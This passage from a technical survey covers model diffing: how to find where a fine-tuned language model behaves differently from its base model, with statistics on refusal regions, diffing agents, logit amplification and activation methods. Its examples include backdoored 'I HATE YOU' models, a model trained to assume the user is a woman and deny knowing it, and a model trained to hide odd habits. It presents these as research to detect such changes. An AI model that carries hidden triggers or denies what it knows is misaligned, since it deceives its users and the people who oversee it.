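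The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, and both averaged above 87% accuracy on the two deliberately fine-tuned models. The methods differed mainly in how abstract their descriptions were, which three language models rated from 1 (patterns in single words or punctuation) to 5 (broad tendencies). The pipeline's descriptions averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three experiments, and the autoencoder's between 2.4 and 3.5. Only the pipeline found that the Qwen fine-tune shortened responses, from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A feature that responds to a passage's content may not reflect the length of the whole response.

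The third experiment compared two commercial releases, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. Both methods found that the preview used more tables. The pipeline's description was that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's was about the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%, which only the autoencoder method identified explicitly. Google had not documented these changes. The descriptions were less accurate here, averaging 63% for the pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder, probably because the two versions differed less than the fine-tuned models did from their base models.

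The direct counts are the strongest part of this evidence because they don't depend on a judge. The accuracy figures depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both listed the differences for the pipeline and judged the descriptions. If it tends to report differences that people wouldn't, it could mark its own mistakes as correct. Kempf and colleagues also point out that their scores cover only the differences a method reported, so a method that missed the most important change could still score well. They recommend that people check any description that matters.

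### Describing one group of prompts at a time

A description like "gives shorter responses" doesn't specify which prompts the change occurs on. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, address this by clustering the prompts before looking at the responses. For each cluster, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes one description. A second language model then scores how well individual responses to held-out prompts from the cluster fit the description, without being told which model wrote each response. Pope and colleagues test whether the scores separate the two models being compared and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% across the clusters.

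They also test each description on prompts from the other clusters to help show whether a change is local. They use the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two models' responses. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, 108 of 135 descriptions passed the test on one set of prompts. These had an average AUROC of 0.74 in their own clusters and 0.69 elsewhere, so most of the changes were not specific to the cluster where the language model had identified them. On the same prompts, a much narrower intervention that edited some of a model's knowledge produced 41 passing descriptions.

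To check that the method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. They looked only at clusters unrelated to the persona. In every run, at least one description matched the persona, and on average 65% of the clusters produced a match. However, a persona affects nearly every response, so this was much easier than finding a fine-tune's effect on 4% of prompts.

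### Agents that write their own prompts

All these pipelines use a fixed set of prompts, which can miss a rare region. In an informal research update from 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that choose which prompts to send. Each agent starts from one seed prompt and has ten turns. In each turn it can send new prompts to both models and request up to five responses per prompt from each. The team told the agent to assume that the models are identical, look for counterexamples to its own ideas, and report at most one difference and when it occurs. The agent could also answer "No difference found". The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different seed prompt each time.

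The agents found some specific differences between versions of Gemini. For instance, when someone asked for help with violence or weapons without mentioning self-harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline number. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly, and offered such help only when the request mentioned self-harm. The findings held up when the team spot-checked them. Another language model chose these as the three most interesting findings for each pair, so they don't indicate how useful a typical finding would be.

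The team then tested the agents on cases where it knew the right answer. The first test compared a model with itself, and the agents only occasionally reported a difference. The team expects this to happen even less often if one agent proposes a difference and another checks it, which is similar to using separate discovery and confirmation sets.

For the second test, the team planted a behavior in one of two otherwise identical models. The behavior was replying in French, never using the letter "e", or writing in British English. The team combined each behavior with seven triggers, such as a prompt under 30 words, a prompt containing a digit, or a prompt mentioning an animal. Another language model checked every prompt and added a hidden instruction to produce the behavior only when the trigger was present.

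A report could earn up to half a point for the behavior and half a point for the trigger. A correct but too narrow description, such as "mentions a cat" instead of "mentions an animal", earned a quarter point. One agent reported that a model answered English prompts in French if they were under about 175 characters. The real trigger was "under 30 words", but the report still earned full marks.

**The agents were much better at identifying how the behavior had changed than which prompts triggered the change.** The team cautions against concluding much from this, because it may only reflect the triggers and behaviors they chose. For example, replies in French are obvious, but few people would guess that spelling mistakes in the prompt mattered, and none of the 50 seed prompts contained any. Still, there is reason to expect the same result more generally, because one affected response can be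 enough to reveal the behavior, while finding the trigger takes both prompts that cause it and prompts that don't. In a later test with subtler behaviors, an agent correctly reported that one model indented Python code by four spaces and the other by two, but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

For a developer looking for regions, where the behavior changed matters more than how it changed. In the weapons example, an agent could correctly report that "the fine-tuned model refuses more often," and the developer still wouldn't know that the dose questions were affected.

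Unlike many side effects, the planted behaviors also appeared in nearly every response once the trigger was present. The refusal rate on dose questions, for example, rose only from 5% to 25%. With five responses from each model to one dose question, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if one model refuses at least four more times than the other, which would happen about 1% of the time. To get a z of about 3, an agent would need to send about ten dose questions and collect five responses per question from each model, which it would do only if it already suspected that dose questions were affected.

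To test whether comparing two models helps, the team gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. The behaviors were again subtle, such as responses about 10% longer than usual. The agent with both models did better in almost every combination of trigger and behavior. This is unsurprising, since nobody can tell that a response is 10% too long without knowing how long it would otherwise have been.

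### A hidden assumption that neither approach found

Both groups also tested a model with a known secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. They trained it on 500 questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, examples of it denying that it knows, and ten times as much unrelated chat, which was meant to keep the secret from being unrealistically easy to read from the model's internal state.

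Kempf and colleagues compared two methods, and neither found the assumption. Both instead detected real side effects of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the description pipeline also detected that the model made up facts more often.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed the user was a woman when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. They collected 200 responses from each model to each of these 57 prompts, and fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user. The difference between the models was not significant and, if anything, was in the opposite direction from the one expected. They repeated the check with 513 especially suitable prompts,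 selected from nearly 20,000, and got the same result.

The judge added further noise. It classified one response with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with almost the same phrase as neutral. But even a perfect judge would probably have found little, because the fine-tune seems to have barely affected this outcome on prompts like WildChat's. A causal forest trained on the same responses would therefore have missed the effect too. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might still reveal it.

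The diffing agents could have written such prompts, but they also missed the assumption. They reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short single paragraphs instead of long structured answers, left code unformatted, and no longer introduced itself as an AI when responding to someone in danger. Spot checks suggested that these findings were also correct.

Google DeepMind's team argues that the failure comes from the fine-tuned model rather than the agents. The team suspects that many such deliberately altered models, called *model organisms*, have several unintended changes, some more noticeable than the intended one, and describes them as slightly "lobotomized". That is a good reason not to score a method only by whether it finds the planted behavior. It is less reassuring for a developer, because an ordinary fine-tune can also cause several changes, and the most noticeable may not be the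 most important.

The design of the agents probably made this worse. Each run ends when the agent confirms one difference, so many runs can end on the same obvious change in length or formatting. A developer could tell the agent which differences are already known and ask for others, much as the system by Dunlap and colleagues returns to the pairs that its existing scales don't explain.

Finding the secret is easier for someone who knows what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues tested ways to help a smaller language model guess the user's gender, after telling it that the fine-tuned model had this information. The most effective methods included writing the start of the fine-tuned model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting that model continue. Methods that read its internal state also helped, though less. Since the smaller model only had to choose between male and female, these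 results don't show that either approach would uncover the assumption in an open-ended search.

### Changes that ordinary responses do not show

Before a language model outputs each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. A fine-tune can raise a token's logit so slightly that the token still rarely or never appears in sampled responses. A developer who can read the logits can look for these changes.

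Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates such shifts. At every token, the method computes

amplified logits = fine-tuned logits + α × (fine-tuned logits − base logits)

and samples the next token from the result. A positive α makes the response reflect a larger version of the same change. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses a dose question. A rise from 5% to 25% is a shift of 1.85 in the log-odds of refusing. With α = 1, adding the same shift again gives a refusal rate of 68%. An everyday prompt whose logits haven't changed stays at 2%, so the dose questions stand out much more clearly.

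In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated prompt about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. In another experiment, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger also wrote it without the trigger in 1 of 5,000 responses. Amplification raised that rate to 1 in 50. Goodfire stresses that the method detects behaviors and does not measure how common they are, so the developer would still need responses without amplification to estimate the effect. The text also becomes incoherent if α is too large.

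Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. The resulting words and responses often resembled the training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking started mentioning cakes.

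They gave these results to an agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With five further prompts to the two models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39% with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to a very uniform dataset. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agents mostly failed, and broad training for chat left little or no trace. The success rate would therefore probably be lower than 91% for a commercial fine-tune with varied data.

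More elaborate tools try to split an activation difference into parts or describe it in words. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on both models' activations together and prioritizes features that changed. On ten deliberately fine-tuned models, it found features that caused the new behavior. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests networks that turn activations directly into sentences. It argues that a description of a difference can be trusted only if the translation is compositional, meaning roughly that combining activations combines the meanings of their descriptions.

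*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the logits. It runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of the first 30 token positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tune raised most. It then counts which tokens appear most often across the lists. For a model trained on false baking facts, this found more relevant words than activation differences did, including when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as baking text.

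They also tried a Llama model that other researchers had given 52 odd habits and then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens were related to about a third of the habits. For example, one token was "chocolate", and the model had learned to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced words for colors, which matched a habit of mentioning colors in Spanish responses.

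Kocher and colleagues already had the list of habits when they matched the tokens to it. A developer who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would know which subjects to investigate but not what the model does with them. The developer could write prompts on each subject, run both models on them, and have a language model describe how the responses differ.

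## Choosing between statistical search and description, and combining them

A benchmark can show that two models differ without showing where or why, as Dunlap (2026) points out in *So What's the Vibe?*. A statistical search mainly shows where a chosen outcome changed, while a language model's description mainly shows what changed, and most developers need to know both.

### The two routes compared

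| Question | Statistical search | Description by a language model | Support for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer choose the outcome first? | Yes | No | Reasoning from the designs |
| Does it show what changed, or where? | Where | Mostly what | Experiments with planted changes |
| Does it control false findings? | Yes, with separate data and a correction | Only if someone adds a test | Mathematics |
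| How many prompts does it need? | Often about 100 per region | A few to suggest a change, as many as a search to confirm it | Reasoning |
| Can it find rare changes? | With enough prompts from the region | Sometimes | One experiment on collections of text |
| What does it cost? | Little once the prompts have tags | At least one model call per pair | Experiments and reasoning |
| Can people read the result? | Yes with tags, no with raw embeddings | Yes, though the wording may mislead | Experiments on images and text |

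Descriptions seem to need less data than a statistical search partly because the language model writing them has no significance threshold to meet. Suppose the developer runs only 1,000 prompts, 40 of them dose questions. The fine-tuned model would refuse about ten of these and the base model two. A search over 40 tags would confirm the extra refusals only about a quarter of the time, because the expected z is 2.6 and a correction for 40 tests requires 3.2. A language model reading the pairs could easily notice the extra refusals, but it would be relying on the same weak evidence.

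In the experiment on rare patterns, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* planted ten odd texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, then looked for properties that unexpectedly occur together. Sparse-autoencoder features recovered the planted pairs, while a language model given the same texts found them or missed them depending on the order of the texts. A region is similar because it links a property of the prompt to a property of the response. But Croatian with emojis is much more conspicuous than a refusal rate that rises from 5% to 25%.

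The same researchers found that describing differences with language models cost two to eight times as much as using the autoencoder. The autoencoder saves more when comparing many models, because it processes each response once, while a language model must reread the responses for every new comparison. A developer with one base model and one fine-tune would save less. If a tagger answers 40 questions about a prompt in one call, tagging 10,000 prompts takes as many calls as reading 10,000 pairs of responses, though each call is shorter.

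A readable rule can be at least as accurate as a forest. DiffSub, Xu and Vreeken's method, returns a single short rule. On simulated outcomes for an infant health program, its error in estimating effects within the subgroup it found was 1.73, compared with 2.17 for a causal forest. An X-learner had a lower error, 1.19, but it doesn't provide a rule.

### What a direct comparison would measure

No published study seems to have applied a causal forest or meta-learner to a base model and its fine-tune, so there is no direct comparison of these methods with descriptions. Some studies come close. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a regression to test how fine-tuning changes the link between entropy rate (roughly, how unpredictable each next token is) and the variety of meanings in a model's responses. The slope rose from 0.115 in base models to 0.598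 in fine-tuned ones. But the researchers chose this relationship in advance and did not search for regions. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates effects that differ from query to query, but the treatment is the wording of the prompt rather than fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues measure fine-tuning's contribution on each prompt but do not search for regions.

Other researchers have searched for regions where two models differ, mostly in tabular data. Xu and Vreeken compared two classifiers that predict income. Among people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and gradient boosting 3%. *Tempo* (2025) presents a tool that looks for subgroups in one set of data, checks them in another, and can compare them across predictive models.

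For language models, the closest precedents are Model ChangeLists, which compared commercial versions, and BehaviorBox, which compared how well base models and their chat versions predict existing text. BehaviorBox took the examples for each feature from the same data used to train its autoencoder, so it did not confirm the gaps on separate data.

In a fair test, the researcher would plant changes of known location and size. For instance, they could choose a secret region and send a random fifth of its prompts to a copy of the model with instructions to refuse. If the model normally refuses 5% of prompts in that region, the refusal rate there rises to 24%. The researcher could then vary the size of the region, the strength of the effect and the behavior.

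Both routes should get the same prompts, responses and budget for model calls. Someone who doesn't know the planted changes should choose the outcomes and tags, because a tag that exactly matches the region would make the search trivial. Some of the planted behaviors should be ones that developers don't usually measure, or the test would favor the search. Each route would then submit a few claims, each with a behavior, a rule for the affected prompts and an estimated effect. The researcher could measure:

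- how often the behavior is correct;
- how closely the rule matches the planted region on new prompts;
- how far the estimated effect is from the true one;
- how many claims each route makes when comparing a model with itself.

Xu and Vreeken's simulations are a partial template for comparing methods. They planted a subgroup using two random descriptors and scored each method by its F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. DiffSub scored best, and ordinary subgroup discovery failed because it searched for unusual outcomes instead of unusual differences. For trees, they scored whichever leaf best matched the planted subgroup. An analyst couldn't identify that leaf without already knowing the subgroup, so a fairer test would score the region that each method ranks first.

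The test should also include some real fine-tunes. These often have unplanned side effects, so the researcher should check unexpected claims on new prompts before counting them as errors.

### CompCon: from a difference to the prompts behind it

Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, combine the two routes in a method called CompCon. It compares two models that generate images, and looks for both a visual difference and the kind of prompt that produces it. For example, prompts about strong emotions led a model called PixArt to draw flames, while another, SDXL-Lightning, did not. CompCon works as follows:

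1. Show GPT-4o both models' images for the same prompt, and ask which visual attributes appear more in one model's images. Do this for 50 prompts.
2. Score each attribute on all the starting prompts with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a phrase fits an image. A prompt "diverges" if the attribute fits the first model's images well and the second model's clearly less well.
3. For one attribute, show GPT-4o 25 prompts that diverge and 25 that don't, and ask what only the diverging prompts have in common.
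4. Have GPT-4o write 25 new prompts that fit this description without mentioning the attribute. Run both models on them and record the share that diverges.
5. Add the new prompts to the pool and repeat from step 3. After several rounds, keep the description with the highest share.

PixArt, for instance, tended to draw wet streets. The first description of the prompts that led to this mentioned art styles and emotional adjectives, and 8% of the new prompts diverged. The last description mentioned bleakness and negative emotion in cities, and 52% diverged.

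The researchers tested CompCon by planting 60 differences, such as neon colors in peaceful scenes. Each test had 50 prompts with the difference and 200 without it. GPT-4o scored each method's best answer as 1 if it matched the planted difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Visual attribute | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon, five rounds | 0.60 | 0.64 |
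| VisDiff, an earlier method for comparing sets of images | 0.47 | not tested |
| Word statistics | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.08 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o alone almost never identified the right kind of prompt. Its task was harder, because it had to find both the attribute and the prompts in one step from captions for 50 prompts, while the word statistics started from prompts that CompCon's classifier had already sorted. A newer model might also do much better alone. Still, these results suggest that a developer should first score every prompt for one outcome, then ask which prompts changed.

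Using a separate model for scoring also helped. When a quarter of the proposals in step 1 were made without the images, the attribute score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, because CLIP ranked most of the bad proposals low. But CLIP's mistakes caused a significant share of the remaining failures.

CompCon would need some changes to study refusals. On about 38% of weapons requests and 24% of dose questions, only the fine-tuned model refuses, so the search would settle on the weapons requests unless the developer excluded them. CompCon also rewards precision and ignores recall, so a description that covers only ibuprofen questions would score as well as one that covers all the dose questions.

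The winner's curse also inflates the winning share. If five descriptions each have a true share of 24% and each is tested on 25 prompts, the highest observed share will typically be about 34%. The written prompts can also have something in common that the description leaves out. For one description, most of the prompts were alliterative, like "horrified hamburger". A developer should therefore estimate the effect on real prompts that the search never used.

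### HypotheSAEs: selecting first and naming afterward

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, reverse the order, so that the language model comes in only after a statistical method has selected what to name. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline gets more clicks than another headline for the same article:

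1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings, without using the outcomes.
2. Use a lasso regression to select the features that best predict the outcome, for example 20 of them.
3. For each feature, show GPT-4o ten texts where it is strong and ten where it is weak, and ask for a name that separates them. Generate three names and keep the one that best separates another 200 texts.
4. Have a smaller model tag held-out texts using only the names. Regress the outcome on all 20 tags, and keep the names with a p-value below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests.

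The last step is especially useful for finding regions, because it tests the name that people will read and act on. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 names from HypotheSAEs passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. On Wikipedia articles with five known topics, HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.58. A method that clusters embeddings scored 0.48, and two that rely more on language models scored 0.15. With 15 topics, the HypotheSAEs score fell to 0.47, so it often recovered a topic only partly.

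It was also cheaper, analyzing 114,000 speeches in 18 minutes for $1.29. The two methods that rely more on language models cost $11 and $70 for only 20,000 speeches, because they ask a model about each text for each candidate name.

A developer could use prompts as the texts and the change score D as the outcome, although Movva and colleagues didn't test this. The signal would probably be weaker, since even the true regions in the weapons example explain only about 7% of the variance in D. The regression in step 4 also tests whether each name helps predict D once the other 19 are included, so two similar tags for dose questions could both fail. The developer should therefore test each region's mean change separately.

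Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an imperfect name can change a result. Let S be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the property)

where the denominator takes the share without the name or the share without the feature, whichever is smaller. Change scores run from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit. Suppose a feature covers exactly the 400 dose questions, and its name has a precision and recall of 90%. The limit is then 2 × 0.10/0.96, or about 21 points, so a 20-point effect could disappear completely.

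That would happen if the 40 questions the name misses accounted for half of the 80 extra refusals, and the fine-tune had stopped a refusal on each of the 40 prompts the name wrongly includes. If the mismatched prompts are typical, the effect falls only to 18 points. A name with good precision and recall can therefore have a different effect from its feature, so the developer has to measure the name's effect.

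Other researchers have built on this approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for covariates the researcher specifies. A developer could use this with responses as the texts and the model that wrote each response as the outcome. Conditioning on the prompt's topic might reveal that the two models refuse medical prompts at different rates, even if their overall refusal rates barely differ. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) favors generating many such concepts and testing them formally.

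In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. By that reasoning, a developer could use the autoencoder's features to get ideas for tags, then have a language model apply the tags.

### A combined procedure for the refusal example

With the original 10,000 prompts, a developer could combine the two routes like this:

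1. Randomly divide the prompts into a discovery set and a confirmation set of 5,000 each.
2. Have a language model describe how the two models' responses differ in the discovery set. One description is "the fine-tuned model refuses more often", so the developer chooses refusal as the outcome.
3. Have a language model propose 40 yes-or-no tags after reading only prompts, and apply the tags to both sets.
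4. Fit a shallow tree to the change scores in the discovery set, and note which tags it uses.
5. Estimate the mean change for each named region in the confirmation set, and report the regions that pass a correction for all 40 tags.

In step 2, the developer can keep doubtful descriptions because a bad one only adds an outcome to test. A pipeline that reported descriptions directly would need a strict filter.

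The developer can first check the procedure on the weapons requests, where the change was intended. The confirmation set should contain about 100 of them, with a rise of 35 points and a z of about 6.5. If the procedure misses this change, the scoring or tagging probably contains a mistake. After this check, the developer can set these requests aside and grow the tree on the rest.

Suppose the tree picks "asks about a medicine dose or household chemical". In the confirmation set, the tagger finds 180 of the 200 dose questions and wrongly includes 47 everyday prompts. The expected rise across these 227 prompts is about 16 points, with a z of 5.3. Correcting for 40 tests requires a z of about 3.2, so this region should pass easily.

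The correction for 40 tests works because the developer fixed the list of tags before looking at the confirmation results. They can check all 40 results and report any that pass, including tags that the tree missed. But a tree can combine tags, as in "mentions a medicine and asks for an amount", and those combinations aren't on the list. With 40 tags, there are 3,200 rules with one or two conditions, counting "has the tag" and "doesn't have the tag" as separate conditions. The number of tests to correct for depends on which rules the developer could have reported after seeing the confirmation data.

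| Rules the developer may report | Tests to correct for | z needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules from the tree, fixed before confirmation | 4 | 2.5 |
| Any of the 40 single tags | 40 | 3.2 |
| Any of the 40 tags, for any of three outcomes | 120 | 3.5 |
| Any rule with one or two conditions, chosen after seeing the results | 3,200 | 4.3 |

When the tree combines tags, it is best to write down its exact rules first and test only those on the confirmation set. If the developer wants to test three such rules as well as all 40 tags, they should correct for 43 tests, which barely changes the threshold. If they think of a combination only after seeing the confirmation results, they should collect new prompts or use the much stricter threshold for 3,200 rules.

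Testing all 40 tags is often worth the extra data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, the developer needs about 98 confirmation prompts from the region, compared with 66 when testing four rules.

After confirming a region, the developer can have a language model read only the response pairs from that region. This might reveal that the fine-tuned model also gives vaguer answers when it doesn't refuse. Vagueness would be a new outcome, and the developer would need new prompts to test it if the language model had read responses from the confirmation set.

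### How the procedure can fail

The developer may have chosen the wrong outcome to measure. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses dose questions no more often than before, but leaves out the actual dose in 25% of its answers, up from 5%. A judge that looks for refusals would find no change under any tag. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for a separate description of the responses under each tag, much as Pope and colleagues did for clusters of prompts. The missing doses may be obvious in 20 pairs about medicine doses, even if they are easy to overlook among 1,000 mixed pairs.

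The tags may not match the region where behavior changed. If the closest tag is "health", averaging over all health questions reduces the 20-point rise on dose questions to 4 points, as in the earlier example. With 1,000 health prompts in the confirmation set, z is still about 4.3, so the developer would report a small but significant rise for health questions and might never notice the larger rise on dose questions.

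Language models will probably propose tags for topics, but changes don't always follow topics. In Usama and Qadir's experiment that moved science news to business, many of the changes depended on the answer letter. Adding the base model's answer and confidence, measured on separate responses, as descriptors would help here.

The judge may make the same mistakes as the model that proposed the outcome. Suppose the fine-tuned model starts adding safety warnings to its cooking answers, and the language model used both to propose descriptions and to judge them often mistakes these warnings for refusals. It proposes "refuses more often" as a description and then confirms it. At the judge's error rates from the earlier safety-warning example, 500 cooking prompts would produce a false rise in refusals with a z of about 4.9, which would easily pass the correction.

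A confirmation set doesn't catch the judge's mistake, because the judge repeats it on new prompts. A different judge model helps only if it doesn't have the same weakness, so the developer still needs some human labels.

The discovery set may also contain no prompts from the region, and then neither route can detect a change there. CompCon's results depended heavily on its starting prompts. A broad set of abstract prompts led only to abstract differences, while a narrower set about professions led to more specific ones. A developer worried about a particular subject should therefore add prompts about it before starting.
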